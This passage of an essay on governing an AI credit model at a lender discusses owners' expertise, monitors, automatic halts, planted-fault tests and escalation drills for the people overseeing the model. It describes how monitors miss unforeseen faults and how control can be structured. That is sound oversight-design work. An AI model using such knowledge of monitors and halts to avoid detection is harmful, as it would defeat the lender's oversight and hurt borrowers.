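The validator needs to know about lending because some of the knowledge comes from people with no technical training. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) discusses sheep farmers in Cumbria whose hills were contaminated by fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills. The official scientists treated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation, and overlooked what the farmers knew. At the lender, an officer may know that many couriers are now paid through three or four apps at once.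 A validator who never talks to the officers might not think to test the language model on bank statements that show this pattern.

Dividing the knowledge also creates gaps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a template for recording each overseer's competence, authority, responsibilities and intentions. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers. The lender could have the same problem if the officers expect the analyst to notice missing courier payments and the analyst expects the officers to report them. Overseers also want clarity about this, and in Faas and colleagues' workshops on marking student tests, a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks was one of the participants' four main requirements.

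### Discussing the work without doing it

An owner might need what Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, call interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge of a field to discuss its work with specialists. They distinguish it from contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to that work. In later papers they define interactional expertise more strictly, as fluency in a field's language that comes from long immersion in specialists' conversation. A validator who can build and test a credit model has contributory expertise. Someone who could not run the validator's tests, but could discuss them with him and judge whether they were adequate, would have interactional expertise.

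*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) gives an example from Collins's own research. From the mid-1990s Collins, who was not a physicist, studied the physicists of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with its director, Barry Barish, about whether the team understood the noise in its instruments well enough to build them at full size. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, and that the extra length of the new 4-kilometre instruments would supply the rest of the sensitivity.

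This sounded decisive, but Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", which the larger instruments would need to get enough light, and it had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise of its own, but he considered this a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle.

An owner would like to ask questions like that. The head of lending could ask whether the vendor tested its agent with the permissions it will have at the lender. She doesn't need immersion to ask whether a test matched the conditions of use. But Collins also knew which difference mattered, which he had learned from years among the physicists.

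Managers of technical projects seem to depend on this kind of knowledge. In *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, Collins and Sanders (2007) interviewed two directors of large scientific projects who had to make technical decisions about sciences they had never contributed to. They attribute the directors' ability to interactional expertise and "referred expertise", or expertise carried over from another field. They suggest that the same may be true of management in general, but two interviews are weak evidence for that.

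### Is this the right standard for an owner?

Few owners could fully meet this standard. Collins had spent nearly ten years with the physicists before he passed a test of his fluency. According to *Virtual diversity*, gaining this expertise requires specialists who will include the learner in their social lives, and the resources to stay with them for an extended period. The head of lending has a department to run and may have three more models from different vendors next year.

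*Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* (2019) proposes a lower standard, "interactional competence", for scholars from the humanities and social sciences who work alongside laboratory scientists. The scholars need to know enough to ask questions that get the scientists to think about ethical and social consequences. This standard is much closer to what a busy manager could learn.

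Collins and Evans are wary of lowering the standard. Their main example is parents who came to believe that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. They were deeply engaged with the subject, but they had not spent time among the specialists and could not tell which scientific papers to ignore. An outsider to physics could make the same mistake with Joseph Weber's 1996 paper on his claimed detections of gravitational waves, which had no influence on specialists. Similarly, an owner who has read a few articles about credit models could rely on a method that validators no longer trust.

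How dangerous this is depends on what she does with her knowledge. If she demands better evidence or restricts the model, a mistake will lose the lender some time and some good loans. A mistake could leave thousands of borrowers with debts they can't repay if she overrules a validator who wants the model stopped. The lender could therefore accept the lower standard for asking questions and stopping the model, but require the board to decide whether to keep using the model against the validator's advice.

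Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, also think that a purely interactional expert often should not have the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility. But they separate technical questions, which are about how the world is, from political ones, which are about preferences and priorities. Decision-makers may reject expert advice on political grounds as long as they do not misrepresent it. For example, the head of lending may tell her board that the lender can afford the extra defaults the validator predicts, but not that the validator had no serious concerns.

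Researchers also disagree about whether conversation is enough to gain expertise. Ribeiro, in *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise*, links different degrees of experience to different kinds of expertise, and compares this framework with accounts from trainees preparing to run a nickel plant in Brazil. Ribeiro and Lima criticise the idea of interactional expertise and stress the role of practice in deep understanding. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that a criminologist can understand crime without stealing or murdering, but accept that people learn more efficiently if they can also see the work. Both sides could therefore support having the head of lending spend a day watching the validator test the model.

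The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objects that a physicist from another field would judge a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass as a specialist. Likewise, a data scientist from another bank might find an error in the validation report that the head of lending would miss. This is a good reason to have an independent validator, but a weaker reason to replace the head of lending as the system's owner, because she has to weigh the error against the needs of the lending business.

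The head of lending also has some referred expertise. Collins, Evans and Weinel describe experienced managers who have learned that scientists often call their own approach simple and ready to use while insisting that rival approaches will fail, and who know when to discount such claims. If she has bought software for 20 years, she has probably heard many of them.

Interactional expertise is therefore the right kind of knowledge for an owner, but requiring it across the whole field would be too much. She needs it for the few questions her decision depends on, such as what the monthly count leaves out. The lender can have someone else, perhaps the validator, keep up with the rest.

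### Where should the power to stop the model sit?

A calculation with invented figures can show when the owner's own understanding matters. Suppose the credit model develops 100 faults of a kind the lender foresaw when it set up its checks. The monitor flags 70, and the validator finds 18 of the other 30 (60%), so the head of lending hears about 88.

Suppose that if she is technically fluent, she acts on 90% of these flags and stops 79 faults. If she isn't, suppose the vendor talks her out of half of them and she stops 44. Now suppose the lender changes the software so that the monitor's alerts halt the model automatically. The halts stop 70 faults, and the owner who isn't fluent stops another 9 by acting on half of the validator's 18 flags. That makes 79, as many as the fluent owner stopped without automatic halts.

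Next, suppose there are 100 faults that nobody foresaw. The monitor flags only 10, because nobody designed it to look for them. The validator still finds 60% of the rest, which is 54, so together they flag 64.

| Who or what can stop the model | Foreseen faults stopped, out of 100 | Unforeseen faults stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent owner | 79 | 58 |
| Owner without fluency | 44 | 32 |
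| Owner without fluency, with automatic halts | 79 | 37 |
| Fluent owner, with automatic halts | 86 | 59 |
| Validator, with automatic halts | 88 | 64 |

With automatic halts, the owner without fluency stops 35 more foreseen faults but only five more unforeseen ones. Most of the warnings about unforeseen faults come from the validator, and the owner still ignores half of them. To stop more unforeseen faults, the lender needs someone who understands the warnings to make the decision, so it has to either make the owner fluent or let the validator halt the model himself.

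The result assumes that a fluent owner acts on more warnings, which the experiments on automation bias did not test. It also depends on the validator. If he found only 20% of the unforeseen faults that the monitor missed, the fluent owner would stop 25 faults and the other owner, with automatic halts, would stop 19. The lender would then gain more by finding a better validator than by training the owner, since a validator who found 60% would raise the other owner's total from 19 to 37. The 60% figure may be optimistic in both cases, because the faults that a monitor misses are probably harder to find.

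The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the monitor raises two false alarms for every foreseen fault it flags, the automatic halts would stop 70 faults but also stop a sound model 140 times. A fluent owner might have dismissed many of those alarms after a phone call, so the table may understate the value of her fluency. The table also gives every fault equal weight, although a wrong score for one applicant matters less than a doubled default rate.

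Moving the decision to the validator also moves part of the accountability to him. He would have to explain to the board why he halted the model, or why he didn't. If the board blames him for missed faults but not for lost loans, he may halt it too often. He would also become less independent, because the next time he tested the model he would be checking his own earlier decision to let it run.

The lender could limit these problems by letting him halt the model for ten working days. If he and the head of lending disagreed after that, the board would have to decide. She would still answer for how the lender treats applicants during the halt, but it would be unfair to blame her for the halt itself, since she had no power to prevent it.

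### Planting faults

The lender can check competence by giving people a fault to find instead of relying on certificates. The 2025 and 2026 trials with doctors and ChatGPT used this method, and Germany's draft standard on human oversight also covers testing for automation bias. The lender could adapt the method most easily for the loan officers, because they judge individual outputs as those doctors did.

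The lender could change the score on one application in 100 and record whether the officer objects. A supervisor would have to correct every planted score before the lender made a decision, so that no applicant was harmed. The lender would also have to count how many correct scores each officer rejected.

Ten weeks of such tests would be too short to judge an individual officer. An officer who handles 40 files a day would meet only 20 planted faults in that time. If she catches 60% of wrong scores in the long run, she could still catch anywhere from 8 to 16 of those 20 by chance. With 30 officers and 600 planted faults, the lender could estimate the average catch rate to within about four percentage points, which is precise enough for the head of lending to judge how far she can rely on the officers as a safeguard.

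The lender can test the monitor and the validator in a similar way. An analyst could take a copy of last year's loan records, double the defaults in the safest band and see whether the monitor raises an alert. An outside specialist could give the validator five copies of the model, two of them with hidden faults. Over time, the results would replace some of the invented percentages in the calculation with measured ones.

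Measuring how well people find unforeseen faults is harder, because whoever plants a fault has foreseen it. The lender could ask a different outsider each year to invent faults and keep them secret from the validator. This would test the validator on faults he had not thought of, but not on faults that nobody has foreseen.

### Escalation drills

The head of lending needs a drill based on the decisions she makes, because she does not review applications and planted scores would not test her. The lender's auditor could give her a realistic monthly report, a reply from the vendor and an hour to decide whether to continue, restrict, stop or escalate. In one version, defaults in the safest band have doubled and the vendor cites the stability index. In another, the same band looks worse only because the report compares older loans with newer ones, and the vendor correctly points this out.

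Some of the models in her test should be sound, because otherwise she could pass by stopping all of them. The auditor should also record what she asked for before she decided, because she could reach the right answer by luck.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes an overseer's ability to act from whether a workable intervention is available at the time. A drill can test both. On a Sunday evening, the auditor could tell her that a test copy of the agent is sending documents to the wrong customers. He could then time how long she takes to reach someone who can stop it, and check that the stop command works. The lender could also switch off the real credit model for a morning to see whether the officers can process applications without it.

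A drill tests knowledge better than it tests willingness to act, because the head of lending doesn't put her lending target at risk when she stops a model in a drill. Similarly, TSB's directors might have done well in an exercise about a delayed migration. An unannounced drill would be more realistic, but the lender would still have to check how she responded to real warnings.

### Questions before approval

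The lender could also require the head of lending to answer the board's questions before she approves a model. Wang (2026), in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, suggests asking where a system should not be used, what data and assumptions it is built on, and what it optimises for. She argues that nobody needs advanced mathematics to decide whether to rely on an AI system. Wang is a chief executive promoting a book, and she draws on nearly a hundred conversations with people who deploy AI. Although such conversations can be a source of useful questions, they can't show that asking those questions leads to better decisions.

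For the credit model, the board might ask:

- Which applicants should the model not score?
- What did the validator leave untested?
- Which faults would the monthly count of late payers miss?
- What result would make you stop the model tomorrow?
- How would the lender process applications if you did?

She could memorise good answers to all of these. Collins got round that problem when he wrote up his argument with Barish. He thought a clear explanation could leave readers feeling they understood the physics when they did not, so he stopped after Barish's apparently decisive point and challenged them to work out his own next question.

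The board could likewise give the head of lending an assurance from the vendor, such as a statement that a monitor had found nothing wrong in the agent's reasoning, and ask what question she would ask next. A good question would be whether anyone had checked which documents the agent actually sent. The validator could write a new example for each approval so that she could not prepare her question in advance.

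Collins and Evans use a more formal test called the imitation game. A judge questions a specialist and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. *The Modified Imitation Game* adapts the test to measure interactional expertise. When Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, the test excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers removed obvious signs of style from the answers.

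An owner does not have to pass as a validator, and a test that rewards people for sounding like specialists could favour an owner who has been well coached. But Collins and Evans also suggest that people who could not pass should ask which questions they would get wrong, and whether those gaps undermine what they are trying to do. It probably doesn't matter if the head of lending cannot explain how the model weighs its inputs. If she cannot explain why a model that passed every test may still be wrong about couriers, though, the lender should teach her before she approves it, or give the power to stop the model to someone who can explain it.
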